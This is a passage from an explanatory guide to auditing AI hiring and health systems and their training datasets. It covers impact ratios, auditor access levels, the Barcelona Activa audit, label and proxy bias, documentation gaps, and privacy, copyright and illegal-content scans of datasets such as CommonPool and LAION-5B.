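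The number of groups grows quickly when an audit combines traits. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, so 3,000 applicants in a month would give an average of 100 in each. The Virginia office recommends at least 100 people per group, but many of the 30 would have fewer. Even 100 can be too few when success is rare. If the screener advances 10 of 100 men and 8 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.8, and advancing one fewer woman would lower it to 0.7. The auditor should choose in advance a few combinations where there is some reason to expect problems, such as older women, and report which others are too small to judge.

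A longer period gives larger groups, but it may mix results from different versions of the model. The best period is usually the longest one in which the model version and the cut-off score stayed the same. If either changed during the audit period, the auditor can report the results from before and after the change separately.

The pass criteria need a date on them that is earlier than the results. Someone who has just seen a ratio of 0.82 will find good reasons why 0.80 was the right threshold all along. For decisions with high stakes, the Virginia office gives these example criteria:

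- an impact ratio of at least 0.85
- a difference between groups of no more than 5 percentage points in how often the system wrongly accepts people, and the same for how often it wrongly rejects them
- no statistically significant difference between groups

The last of these criteria shouldn't be used alone, because an organisation can meet it more easily by testing fewer people. The criteria should also allow a verdict of "too little data to tell". Otherwise, a test on a group of only twelve applicants will usually count as a pass.

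Finally, the company should specify in the scope who may stop the system. Under the Virginia guidebook, an agency can't deploy a system with an unjustified disparity until it has fixed the problem. If the system is already in use, somebody has to switch it off, and that person will hesitate if the recruiters have no other way to get through 3,000 résumés a month. The company therefore needs a fallback, perhaps temporary staff or an older, simpler filter that it has also tested. It may also need the fallback because the vendor can stop the system. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts.

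### What NIST, ISO and the European checklist add

An organisation can base some of this work on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing includes keeping an inventory of AI systems. Mapping means describing the context of use and the people affected, and it comes before measuring. Managing includes assigning responsibility for shutting down a system that performs badly. The framework doesn't set a threshold for acceptable bias. It is most useful to an organisation that has many AI systems and no settled way of dealing with them.

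The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish joint standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. It requires risk assessments, assessments of the effects on people, and internal audits. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers how a vendor manages AI, so it doesn't show a buyer that a particular résumé screener treats women fairly. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management, based on ISO's general risk standard, and is not meant for certification.

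Galdon Clavell's checklist for the European Data Protection Board is much more specific about evidence. It ties most of its questions to articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For example, the inspector looks for a comparison of the AI with other ways of doing the job, and for a description of the contexts where nobody should use it. The checklist is long, and Galdon Clavell accepts that an inspector may not get through every source of bias. The minimum is to define the protected groups, test the outputs, examine the training data and calculate fairness measures. The checklist dates from January 2023, before the AI Act, and is not the board's official position.

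The checklist is the most practical of these documents for a first audit of one system. None of them specifies an acceptable impact ratio, so the hiring company still has to choose and defend its own criteria.

### Levels of access

What an auditor can find out also depends on what the vendor and the deployer hand over. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access.

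With black-box access, the auditor can only feed in cases and look at the outputs. This can show that a résumé scores lower under a woman's name, but not why, and it reveals little about kinds of résumé the auditor didn't think to test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this level of access, because the outputs are evidence about the actual system and don't depend on the vendor's description of it. Software also suits this kind of test because the auditor can submit many copies of the same résumé, which a human recruiter would notice.

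White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The auditor can then trace which inputs drive a score and search systematically for cases where the model fails. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that this access typically excludes the training data. An auditor might see that postcode strongly affects the score and still not know what in the past decisions led the model to use it.

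Casper and colleagues call the third kind outside-the-box access. It covers training data, documentation, the company's own test results and details of how people use the system. These records can show who is missing from the data, or that the vendor knew about a disparity and shipped the product anyway. They don't establish how the current model behaves, because documents go out of date and some were wrong when written.

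Vendors worry about trade secrets and security, but Casper and colleagues think safeguards can keep the risks small. They also want auditors to state what access they had, since a clean result is weaker evidence if the auditor saw little. For the résumé screener, black-box access and the company's own log of decisions would be enough for most comparisons between groups. The company would usually need the vendor's help to explain a gap and fix it at its source.

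### The Barcelona Activa audit

An audit published in August 2026 shows how much the scope can change the result. Analysts at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, use the commercial recruitment platform TalentClue to find candidates for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Galdón-Clavell also wrote the European checklist and is the founder and chief executive of Eticas.ai, the firm behind the audit, according to Mozilla. The audit's funding, from an EU research project, restricted it to bias and fairness, so it did not assess privacy.

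The audit divides the process into seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to a single analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords, and nobody records which ones.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, where the available filters include sex and age.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles. Nobody records whom it left out.
6. The analyst draws up a shortlist, without written criteria.
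7. The employer interviews people and decides. The agency does not systematically collect the results.

TalentClue's vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks candidates, or share the results of any fairness tests. The auditors therefore had good records from the agency but none from inside the platform. They could find gaps between groups but could not tell whether the gaps came from the pool of candidates, the software or the analysts. Analysts could also filter candidates by sex, which would nearly always be direct discrimination, and the agency had no way of knowing whether anyone did. The agency could ask the vendor to remove that filter, or at least log its use, without waiting for further analysis.

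Over the whole process, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result needs some caution because the records at the last stage were patchy. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell split them by type of vacancy.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
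|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Galdón-Clavell used the four-fifths threshold, which flags the middle salary band and the full-time jobs. The Virginia office's example threshold of 0.85 would also have flagged the best-paid jobs. The shortlisting gap between the sexes was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55, with analysts shortlisting 10.4 percent of women and 13.3 percent of men. Women's profiles went to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than those for men's profiles. This salary gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors, so the mix of sectors can't fully explain it.

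These results do not prove that anyone discriminated. The audit could not compare equally qualified men and women because the data lacked candidates' skills, qualifications and work experience. The salary comparison must also leave out some entries, presumably those without a recorded salary, because men's shortlisting rate over the whole dataset was 11.89 percent, higher than in any of the three salary bands. Still, a ratio of 0.786 in such a large dataset is a good reason to have someone compare shortlisted and rejected candidates in a sample of mid-salary vacancies.

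Some of the other findings are much weaker. Analysts shortlisted 3.5 percent of non-binary candidates, a ratio of 0.295 to men, but that is only 10 of 285 entries. The audit adds that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5 percent, it would have forwarded only one or two. The figures for candidates from outside the EU can't both be right. The audit counts 242 of them and says the agency forwarded 0.077 percent, which would be less than one person. It also reports that 24 percent of records lack gender, yet it counts more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women among 497,000 entries, which leaves at most 17,000, or about 3 percent, without a gender. "Records" may mean something different in the two places. The agency should get the underlying counts before it acts on any of these figures.

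The most striking claim is that the dataset contains nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell lists this among the disparities that an overall comparison misses, but concedes that someone may have cut off the ages or removed those entries while cleaning the data. That seems the most likely explanation, because employers' prejudice or analysts' age filters could make older candidates rare but would be unlikely to leave none in 497,000 entries. The dataset also covers five years, so for the absence to be real, every candidate who was 53 at the start would have had to drop out before turning 55.

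The agency did work with older jobseekers in those years. Barcelona Activa's *The Mentoring + programme concludes the 2022 editions* (2022) describes a scheme for unemployed people over 50. In a press release, Barcelona Activa (2021) reported that about 80 percent of the users of its job information points were aged 25 to 54, so about a fifth were younger or older. These services differ from the one in the audit, so they don't settle the question, but a count of registered candidates by year of birth from the original database would settle it.

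The choice of period mattered as much as the choice of groups. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 percent over the same years, which alone would have halved the gap. But the ratio of the lower rate to the higher also improved, from roughly 0.69 to 0.87 if the two sexes' rates averaged 18 percent in 2017 and 9 percent in 2022. The audit gives the mid-salary ratio of 0.786 only for the five years combined. Much of that disparity may therefore date from the early years, and the agency can't tell from the published figures whether it still had the problem in 2022.

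Galdón-Clavell concludes that deployers should monitor their systems continuously as well as commission periodic audits. Eticas sells software for such monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The yearly figures still support the advice, because an auditor who looked only at 2017 would have written a very different report on the service from one who looked only at 2022.

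## Auditing a dataset for bias

The Barcelona records contained nobody aged 55 or over. An auditor can find such a gap by counting rows, before anyone runs a model. Most other checks on a dataset are nearly as simple and require the data and a column for each protected trait.

Suppose the hiring company's vendor hands over the 60,000 past applications it used to train its model. Each has a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label is whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. (Whether the vendor had the right to use the applications is a separate question.) If the vendor won't share them, the company can run the same checks on its own applicant records, but it will learn less about the causes of the model's behavior.

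### Who is in the data

The auditor divides each group's share of the dataset by its share of the people the system will be used on. If people aged 55 and over make up 4 percent of the vendor's applications and 16 percent of the company's applicants, the ratio is 0.25. No law sets a threshold, but a ratio this far below 1 is a warning that the model may work badly for older applicants. A hospital that hires nurses should compare the data with applicants for nursing jobs rather than with the general population, which has a very different mix of men and women.

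The auditor should also count each group by label. Four percent of 60,000 is 2,400 older applicants, but if recruiters invited only 2 percent of them, the model has just 48 examples of a successful older applicant to learn from.

Collecting equal numbers from each group sometimes corrects bias, but it can also achieve very little. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from chest X-rays. It measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. For consolidation, in which fluid fills part of the lung, a model trained on an ordinary sample had an AUC of 0.790 for White patients and 0.737 for Black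 patients. Training on equal numbers of White and Black patients gave AUCs of 0.790 and 0.736.

A balanced dataset can still produce a biased model for several reasons. One group may be more varied, so the same number of examples covers it less well. A feature may mean different things in different groups, as when an illness has different symptoms in men and women and a single model learns only the more common pattern. The labels may also be wrong more often for one group, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

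Gulamali and colleagues propose a measure, AEquity, that estimates from a small sample how hard each group's data are to learn. They use it to decide whether to collect equal numbers from each group or concentrate on one. In one set of X-ray tests, the gap between Black and White patients shrank by between 29 and 96.5 percent, depending on the condition. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it shrank by 90.6 percent, and the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for White patients. For consolidation, the gap shrank by 29 percent, but the AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients. Because the gap can shrink while the model gets worse for both groups, an auditor should ask for each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

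Gulamali and colleagues also report a previously unknown bias in data on 47,261 people from a US national health survey, which researchers use to predict deaths. Prioritising data from Black participants, and predicting death within five years instead of one, cut the racial gap in accuracy by up to 80 percent. This evidence is weaker, partly because the new model predicts deaths over a longer period than the old one, which may account for some of the improvement. The diagnosis of bias also depends on the combined data being harder to learn than either group's data alone, but the published difficulty score is 7.00 both for the combined data and for White participants.

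### What the label measures

A label usually stands in for a quality that is harder to measure. The vendor wants to know who would do the job well, but its label records whom recruiters liked. To check a label, the auditor finds an independent measure of that quality, at least for a sample, and compares people from different groups who have the same label or score. If the women whom recruiters turned down were better qualified than the men they turned down, the label reflects a higher standard for women.

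The best-known comparison of this kind is *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It studied a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools assessed about 200 million people a year.

The researchers obtained records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

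The algorithm did well at predicting its label, cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, $5,147 and $4,995 a year respectively at the median score. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients' health, they found that Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes at the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, probably for reasons that include difficulty in getting to a doctor and distrust of the health system. The algorithm therefore scored patients who received less care as if they needed less.

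Impact ratios would have made the algorithm look biased against White patients. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the cut-off, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than White patients, whose impact ratio was about 0.63. The researchers found the bias against Black patients when they accounted for how sick people were.

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. A hospital could not do this in practice, because it has to choose patients before it knows how sick they will be. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, which differed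 only in their label:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The rise from 14.1 to 26.7 percent is a better guide to how much changing the label can help. But the health-based model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that wants the programme to save money.

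The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, and the share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer corrected more of the bias by changing the label. It first repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients in its own data and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

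Even the count of chronic conditions is an imperfect label, since a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count understates their needs too.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) later studied what a developer can do when cost is the only label available. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, they trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. Past costs predict future costs well, but partly because they reflect how easily someone gets care.

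Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule from this: a developer should drop an input if, with the other inputs held constant, its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs. Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which a developer might get by measuring it for a small sample.

Ordinary quality checks would probably have missed the problem with cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Gulamali and colleagues add that models predict all three labels about equally well for both races, so equal accuracy doesn't show that a label is sound.

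### How people labelled the data

When people assign the labels, the auditor asks at least two of them to label the same sample independently and compares how often they disagree for each group. Suppose two recruiters reread 200 applications from people with domestic degrees and 200 from people with foreign degrees. They disagree about 20 of the domestic applications (10 percent) and 44 of the foreign ones (22 percent). The label depends more on which recruiter read the application when the applicant has a foreign degree.

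Annotators may disagree because their instructions are unclear. In *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), 22 volunteers checked descriptions of datasets against the papers that introduced them. They agreed poorly about who the "publisher" was, because some took it to mean the website that hosted the data and others the journal or the researchers' employer. The way to fix this is to define the term more clearly, not to replace the annotators.

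Auditors often report annotator agreement corrected for chance. Arda and colleagues used two such statistics because a common one, Krippendorff's alpha, can look low when nearly every item gets the same label, even if annotators rarely disagree. If recruiters reject 98 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, alpha can differ between the groups for that reason alone. Auditors should therefore report the raw disagreement rates alongside alpha.

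Annotators can also agree and be wrong, for instance if both recruiters undervalue foreign degrees. To measure errors, the auditor has experts relabel a sample from each group without seeing the original labels. If the experts judge that 30 of 200 rejected applicants with foreign degrees deserved an interview, and 12 of 200 with domestic degrees, the error rates are 15 and 6 percent. The auditor should do this for several traits. Gulamali and colleagues cite a study of X-rays labelled as showing nothing wrong. Errors were more common for patients over 80, but not for any race or sex.

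The annotators' backgrounds can also matter, especially in judgements about language. Someone who doesn't know a dialect may mistake friendly teasing for abuse. *HatePRISM* (2025) lists questions about hate-speech datasets, including whether the documentation gives the annotators' age, race, religion and language proficiency, and whether they were representative of the groups that the abuse targets.

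### Which features reveal the protected trait

To look for proxies, the auditor trains a separate model to predict the protected trait from the other features, and tests it on records left out of training. An AUC near 0.5 means the features reveal almost nothing about the trait, while an AUC of 0.9 means they predict it so well that deleting the trait would hide very little.

A single feature can partly reveal an applicant's sex. Suppose that 200 of 500 women and 50 of 500 men have a gap of a year or more in their employment. Guessing "woman" for everyone with a gap and "man" for everyone else is right for 200 women and 450 men, or 65 percent of applicants, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If past recruiters favoured men, a model trained on their decisions without the sex column can still reproduce much of that preference by penalising gaps, and 80 percent of the people it penalises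 will be women.

Real datasets have many proxies for protected attributes. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address often predicts race fairly accurately and that a person's choice of words can reveal their sex. Removing one proxy may change little, because the others carry the same information. The auditor should therefore try removing related features together, such as postcode, school and commuting distance, and see how far the AUC falls.

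Removing every proxy is rarely practical. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of parole decisions, where the number of previous offences partly reflects biased policing. Removing all such data might leave a developer with almost nothing. Some proxies are also legitimate requirements. A nursing licence correlates with sex, but a hospital still has to ask for it. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics tells agencies to record any feature that correlates strongly with a protected trait and explain why its use is justified.

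A proxy does harm only if the model uses it, and Ferrara proposes a test for this. The auditor first calculates how much each feature raised or lowered each person's score, then trains a second model to predict the protected trait from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the scoring model is relying on different features for different groups, or on the same features to different extents. Ferrara treats this as proof of unequal treatment, which goes too far as a legal conclusion because the nursing licence could produce the same result. The auditor can still use the test to identify which features to investigate.

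Even if the developer removes the protected trait from the model's inputs, the auditor needs to keep it in a separate file for these checks.

### Where values are missing

The auditor calculates, for each column, the percentage of blank entries in each group. A large difference is a warning, and how much harm it does depends on what the developer did with the blanks. Suppose the scores from a skills test are missing for 5 percent of younger applicants and 20 percent of those aged 55 and over:

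- If the developer replaced blanks with zero, a fifth of older applicants have the worst possible score whatever their ability.
- If the developer deleted incomplete records, the 2,400 older applicants shrink to 1,920.
- If the developer let the model use the fact that a score is missing, the blank itself becomes a proxy for age.

Blanks in medical records are particularly easy to misread. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have been tested, and people with poor access to care are more likely to be untested. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that health records may also have missing or incorrect data on race, which makes every comparison between races less certain.

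Values can also be present but wrong. The same article describes pulse oximeters, devices that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, whose readings have been systematically biased by race because of differences in skin. To find this kind of error, the auditor needs a more accurate measurement, such as a blood test, for some of the same patients, because counting missing values won't reveal it.

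### Datasheets and how completely people fill them in

A data file rarely shows who labelled the data or how missing values were handled. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document recording such details. A datasheet covers why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what uses it suits, and who distributes and maintains it. An auditor can check these claims and quickly see what the creators never recorded.

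Most documentation falls well short of this. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the web pages of 100 popular datasets against a list drawn mainly from the datasheet questions. Very few datasets had more than half of the applicable information. Nearly all described previous uses, but only 39 percent explained how the creators had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, and 2 percent named uses to avoid. The work first appeared in 2023, so some pages have probably improved since.

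All 25 datasets from the repository OpenML included information about missing values, but none of the 25 from Hugging Face did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to what each site builds into its standard description of a dataset.

Arda and colleagues provide more recent figures. They examined 602 papers that introduced datasets, most of them popular ones, for the 30 items in Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets that software can read. The papers covered 64 percent of the items on average. A language model read 500 of the papers without human review, so the average is approximate. People checked the results for the rest, and in a test set of 88 of those papers the gaps were in the places that matter most for a bias audit:

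| Information | Papers that gave it, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | 88 |
| Limitations | 85 |
| Known biases | 68 |
| Who the annotators were | 38 |
| When the data were collected | 24 |
| Missing data | 11 |
| How the creators filled in missing values | 2 |

Of the 88 papers, 82 explained the labelling procedure, but fewer than half described the annotators. Some of the information left out of the papers may appear on the datasets' web pages, and a paper on a dataset without missing values has no need to explain how they were filled in.

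NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, now requires datasets submitted in 2026 to include Croissant's responsible-AI information. That should help with public research data, but the requirement doesn't apply to a vendor's private collection of job applications. The hiring company has to ask the vendor for the same information, preferably before signing the contract, while the vendor still has a reason to find it.

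## Auditing a dataset for privacy, copyright and illegal content

The hiring company's vendor trained its model on 60,000 past applications. Even if every group is well represented and the labels are sound, the vendor may have had no right to use the applications. Applicants sent them to employers to get a job, and probably nobody asked the applicants about using them to train a commercial product. Other datasets contain copyrighted work that the developer had no licence to copy, or images that are a crime to possess.

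The auditor can check for these problems in five steps:

1. Trace each part of the dataset to its source and find the licence or contract that covers it.
2. Check whether the people who own the data, or appear in it, agreed to this use or tried to refuse it.
3. Scan for personal data.
4. Scan for material that is unlawful to hold.
5. Record the legal basis for each use.

Most of the published evidence comes from datasets that researchers scraped from the web, because outsiders can inspect them. The audit steps are the same for a vendor's private collection.

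### Tracing sources and licences

A training dataset is often a mixture, so the auditor starts with a list of its parts. Suppose the vendor admits that it used more than the 60,000 applications:

| Part | How the vendor got it | Permission on file | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 applications | From employers that use its software | Contracts that allow use "to improve our services" | Did anyone tell the applicants? |
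| 20,000 sample résumés | From a site where people share datasets | The page says "free for any use" | Did the uploader have the right to say so? |
| 5,000 job descriptions | Scraped from job boards | None | Do the boards' terms forbid scraping? |
| A general language model | Licensed from an AI company | A commercial licence | What did that company train it on? |

The second row is a common source of mistakes, because a licence isn't valid if the person who granted it didn't own the material. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. *A Large-Scale Audit of Dataset Licensing and Attribution in AI* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 percent of datasets, and that more than half of the licence labels were wrong. The true licence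 was often stricter than the one on the site. The group cut the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30 percent by checking the original papers and repositories.

The auditor should therefore look for the creator's own licence and save a dated copy, since web pages change. If the creator built the dataset from older ones, the auditor has to check the older datasets' licences too. A "non-commercial" condition three datasets back can still matter to a software vendor.

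### Consent and opt-out signals

People who put material on the web have several ways to refuse to let others copy it, none of them standard. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for such refusals in English-captioned subsets of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion links to web images, each with a caption. Its creators released it for research in 2023, and it had more than 2 million downloads by July 2025.

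**Copyright notices.** About 2.6 percent of the pairs had a copyright notice in the caption, the image or the metadata, the hidden information that cameras and editing programs attach to a file. That suggests about 122 million in the whole dataset. Most of the notices were in the metadata, and an auditor who searched only the captions would have found about 8 percent of them. Copyright protects a work even without a notice, but a notice makes it hard for a developer to claim not to have known that the work was protected.

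**Watermarks.** The researchers found watermarks on 106 of 955 random images (11 percent). Software was bad at finding them. The most precise of four detectors missed 41 percent of the watermarked images, and only about 51 percent of the images it flagged had watermarks. Its overall accuracy was 89.1 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 88.9 percent.

**Terms of service.** The 50 most common web domains supplied about 45 percent of the English pairs, and 60 percent of those pairs came from domains whose terms forbid scraping. So at least a quarter of all the English pairs came from such domains. This estimate is rough because many links lead to a company that only stores images for other websites, and CommonPool doesn't record the page where each image appeared. The terms the image's owner chose may be stricter or looser than the storage company's.

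**Instructions to crawlers.** A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Of the image-text pairs from sites whose file mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, 93 percent came from sites that disallowed it entirely. Only 4 percent of the pairs from sites with a rule for all crawlers came from sites that disallowed every crawler entirely. Many site owners evidently object to AI companies in particular. But the standard script for downloading the CommonPool images doesn't identify itself as GPTBot, so a rule against GPTBot has no effect on it.

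A site owner's signals about AI training can change after a developer collects the data. CommonPool's links come from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022, before most site owners had thought about AI training. The Data Provenance Initiative's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that, within a year, site owners had used robots.txt to close off 28 percent of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a large collection of web text. An auditor should record when the developer collected each source, what the owner's signals were on that date and what they are now.

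The legal force of these signals varies. In the United States, ignoring robots.txt isn't unlawful in itself, though breaking a site's terms can lead to a contract claim. EU copyright law lets companies with lawful access to a work copy it for data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of.

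For the vendor's 60,000 applications, the relevant refusals are deletion requests. The auditor can pick 50 people who asked an employer or the vendor to delete their data and search the training file for their records. If any remain, the deletion process doesn't reach the training data.

### Scanning for personal data

Scanning software looks for personal data by matching patterns, such as the 16 digits of a card number, and by using language models to recognise names and addresses. For images, it first has to extract any text. The software misses some personal data and flags some text that isn't personal data, so an auditor should treat its output as a list of things to check.

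Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) did this for CommonPool in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They took a random subset of 12.8 million pairs, a thousandth of the dataset, and tried to download the images in April 2025. About 21 percent of the links failed. In nearly a fifth of those failures, the website refused access to an image that CommonPool's creators had downloaded two years earlier.

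Microsoft's detection tool, Presidio, flagged names in 1.3 million captions and what looked like government identity numbers in about 4,000. Many of these were false alarms, including random strings of digits, so the researchers inspected flagged items by eye before counting them. They confirmed pictures of credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. They present these as examples and don't estimate a total.

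They did estimate the number of résumés, with stricter checks:

- A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 still downloaded.
- After discarding illegible documents, obvious fakes and images of other things, the researchers had 805.
- They then searched for each person online, and counted a résumé only if a public profile or news article shared the name and at least three other details, such as job title, city and graduation year. That left 168.

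Of the 168 résumés, 112 included a physical address. Some disclosed the applicant's disability, religion or criminal record, and others gave referees' contact details or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The children and referees had presumably not agreed to any of this. Many of the résumés were on image-hosting sites that may have copied them from elsewhere, so a person's résumé might still be in the dataset even if they had deleted the original.

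CommonPool's creators had tried to protect privacy. Their download script blurs any face that a detection program found, unless the user switches the blurring off. To test this, Hong and colleagues ran a second program, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random pairs. In 1,445 images it found at least one face where the original program had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445:

| What the image showed | Images |
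|---|---|
| A human face | 854 |
| A drawing or cartoon | 357 |
| No face | 234 |

At a rate of 854 in 100,000, the whole dataset would contain about 109 million images with an unblurred face. The researchers give a range of 100 to 119 million. Most of the faces were under 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise, but some were clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers counted only faces that Rekognition found, and only in images where the blurring program had missed every face.

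The privacy filter also did not cover the metadata. About 102,000 images in the subset had location tags. In a sample of 5,000 of these, 29 percent had precise coordinates, and about 6 percent of those with precise coordinates also included someone's full name.

Nearly everything in a file of job applications is personal data, so the vendor's auditor has to ask which details the model did not need. A photograph, a date of birth or a referee's phone number adds privacy risk and may also act as a proxy for a protected trait.

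### What a sample can rule out

Nobody can look at 12.8 billion images, so the findings are estimates from a sample. For a rare item, the margin of error on the count is roughly twice the count's square root. For the 168 résumés found, that is about 26, so the count could plausibly have been from about 142 to 194. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 142,000 to 194,000 résumés in the full dataset.

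The first version of the paper reported "at least 142,000" résumés and 102 million faces. The later version reports 136,000 to 200,000 résumés and at least 100 million faces, because it widens the margins of error to account for several estimates each having a chance of being wrong. The counts of 168 and 854 fit both sets of estimates, so the lower figures don't mean the researchers found less.

A dataset can contain problem items even if a random sample of it has none. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 random items and finds no identity documents. If the true share of such documents is *p*, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the share is below 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives the same limit.

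An upper limit of 0.1 percent is 60 documents in the vendor's 60,000 applications, but 12.8 million in CommonPool. To get the upper limit for CommonPool down to 12,800, the auditor would have to check 3 million items and find nothing. The calculation also assumes that the check catches every identity document. If the software detects only half of them, the upper limit doubles.

Audit reports should therefore state the sample size and the upper limit instead of writing "no personal data found".

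### Illegal material and LAION-5B

Random sampling is close to useless for finding material that is serious but very rare. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list contained 3,226 links to suspected child sexual abuse images, many of which outside organisations had confirmed.

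That is about one link in 1.8 million. A random sample of 3,000 links would have had less than a 0.2 percent chance of including one. Thiel instead used LAION's safety scores to pick out likely links and sent them to services that check images against databases of known abuse material. The services compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from the images, so nobody needs to view a picture to find a match.

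LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations, including Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. However, hash lists include only images that someone has already identified. The new release also does not affect copies of the old list or models already trained on it.

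An auditor should plan a scan for child sexual abuse images with a lawyer. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, and auditing a dataset is rarely a defence. Auditors usually have an authorised service do the matching, and report any matches to the national hotline without viewing or copying the images. The auditor should record how many items the service checked, which lists it used and the date of the check.

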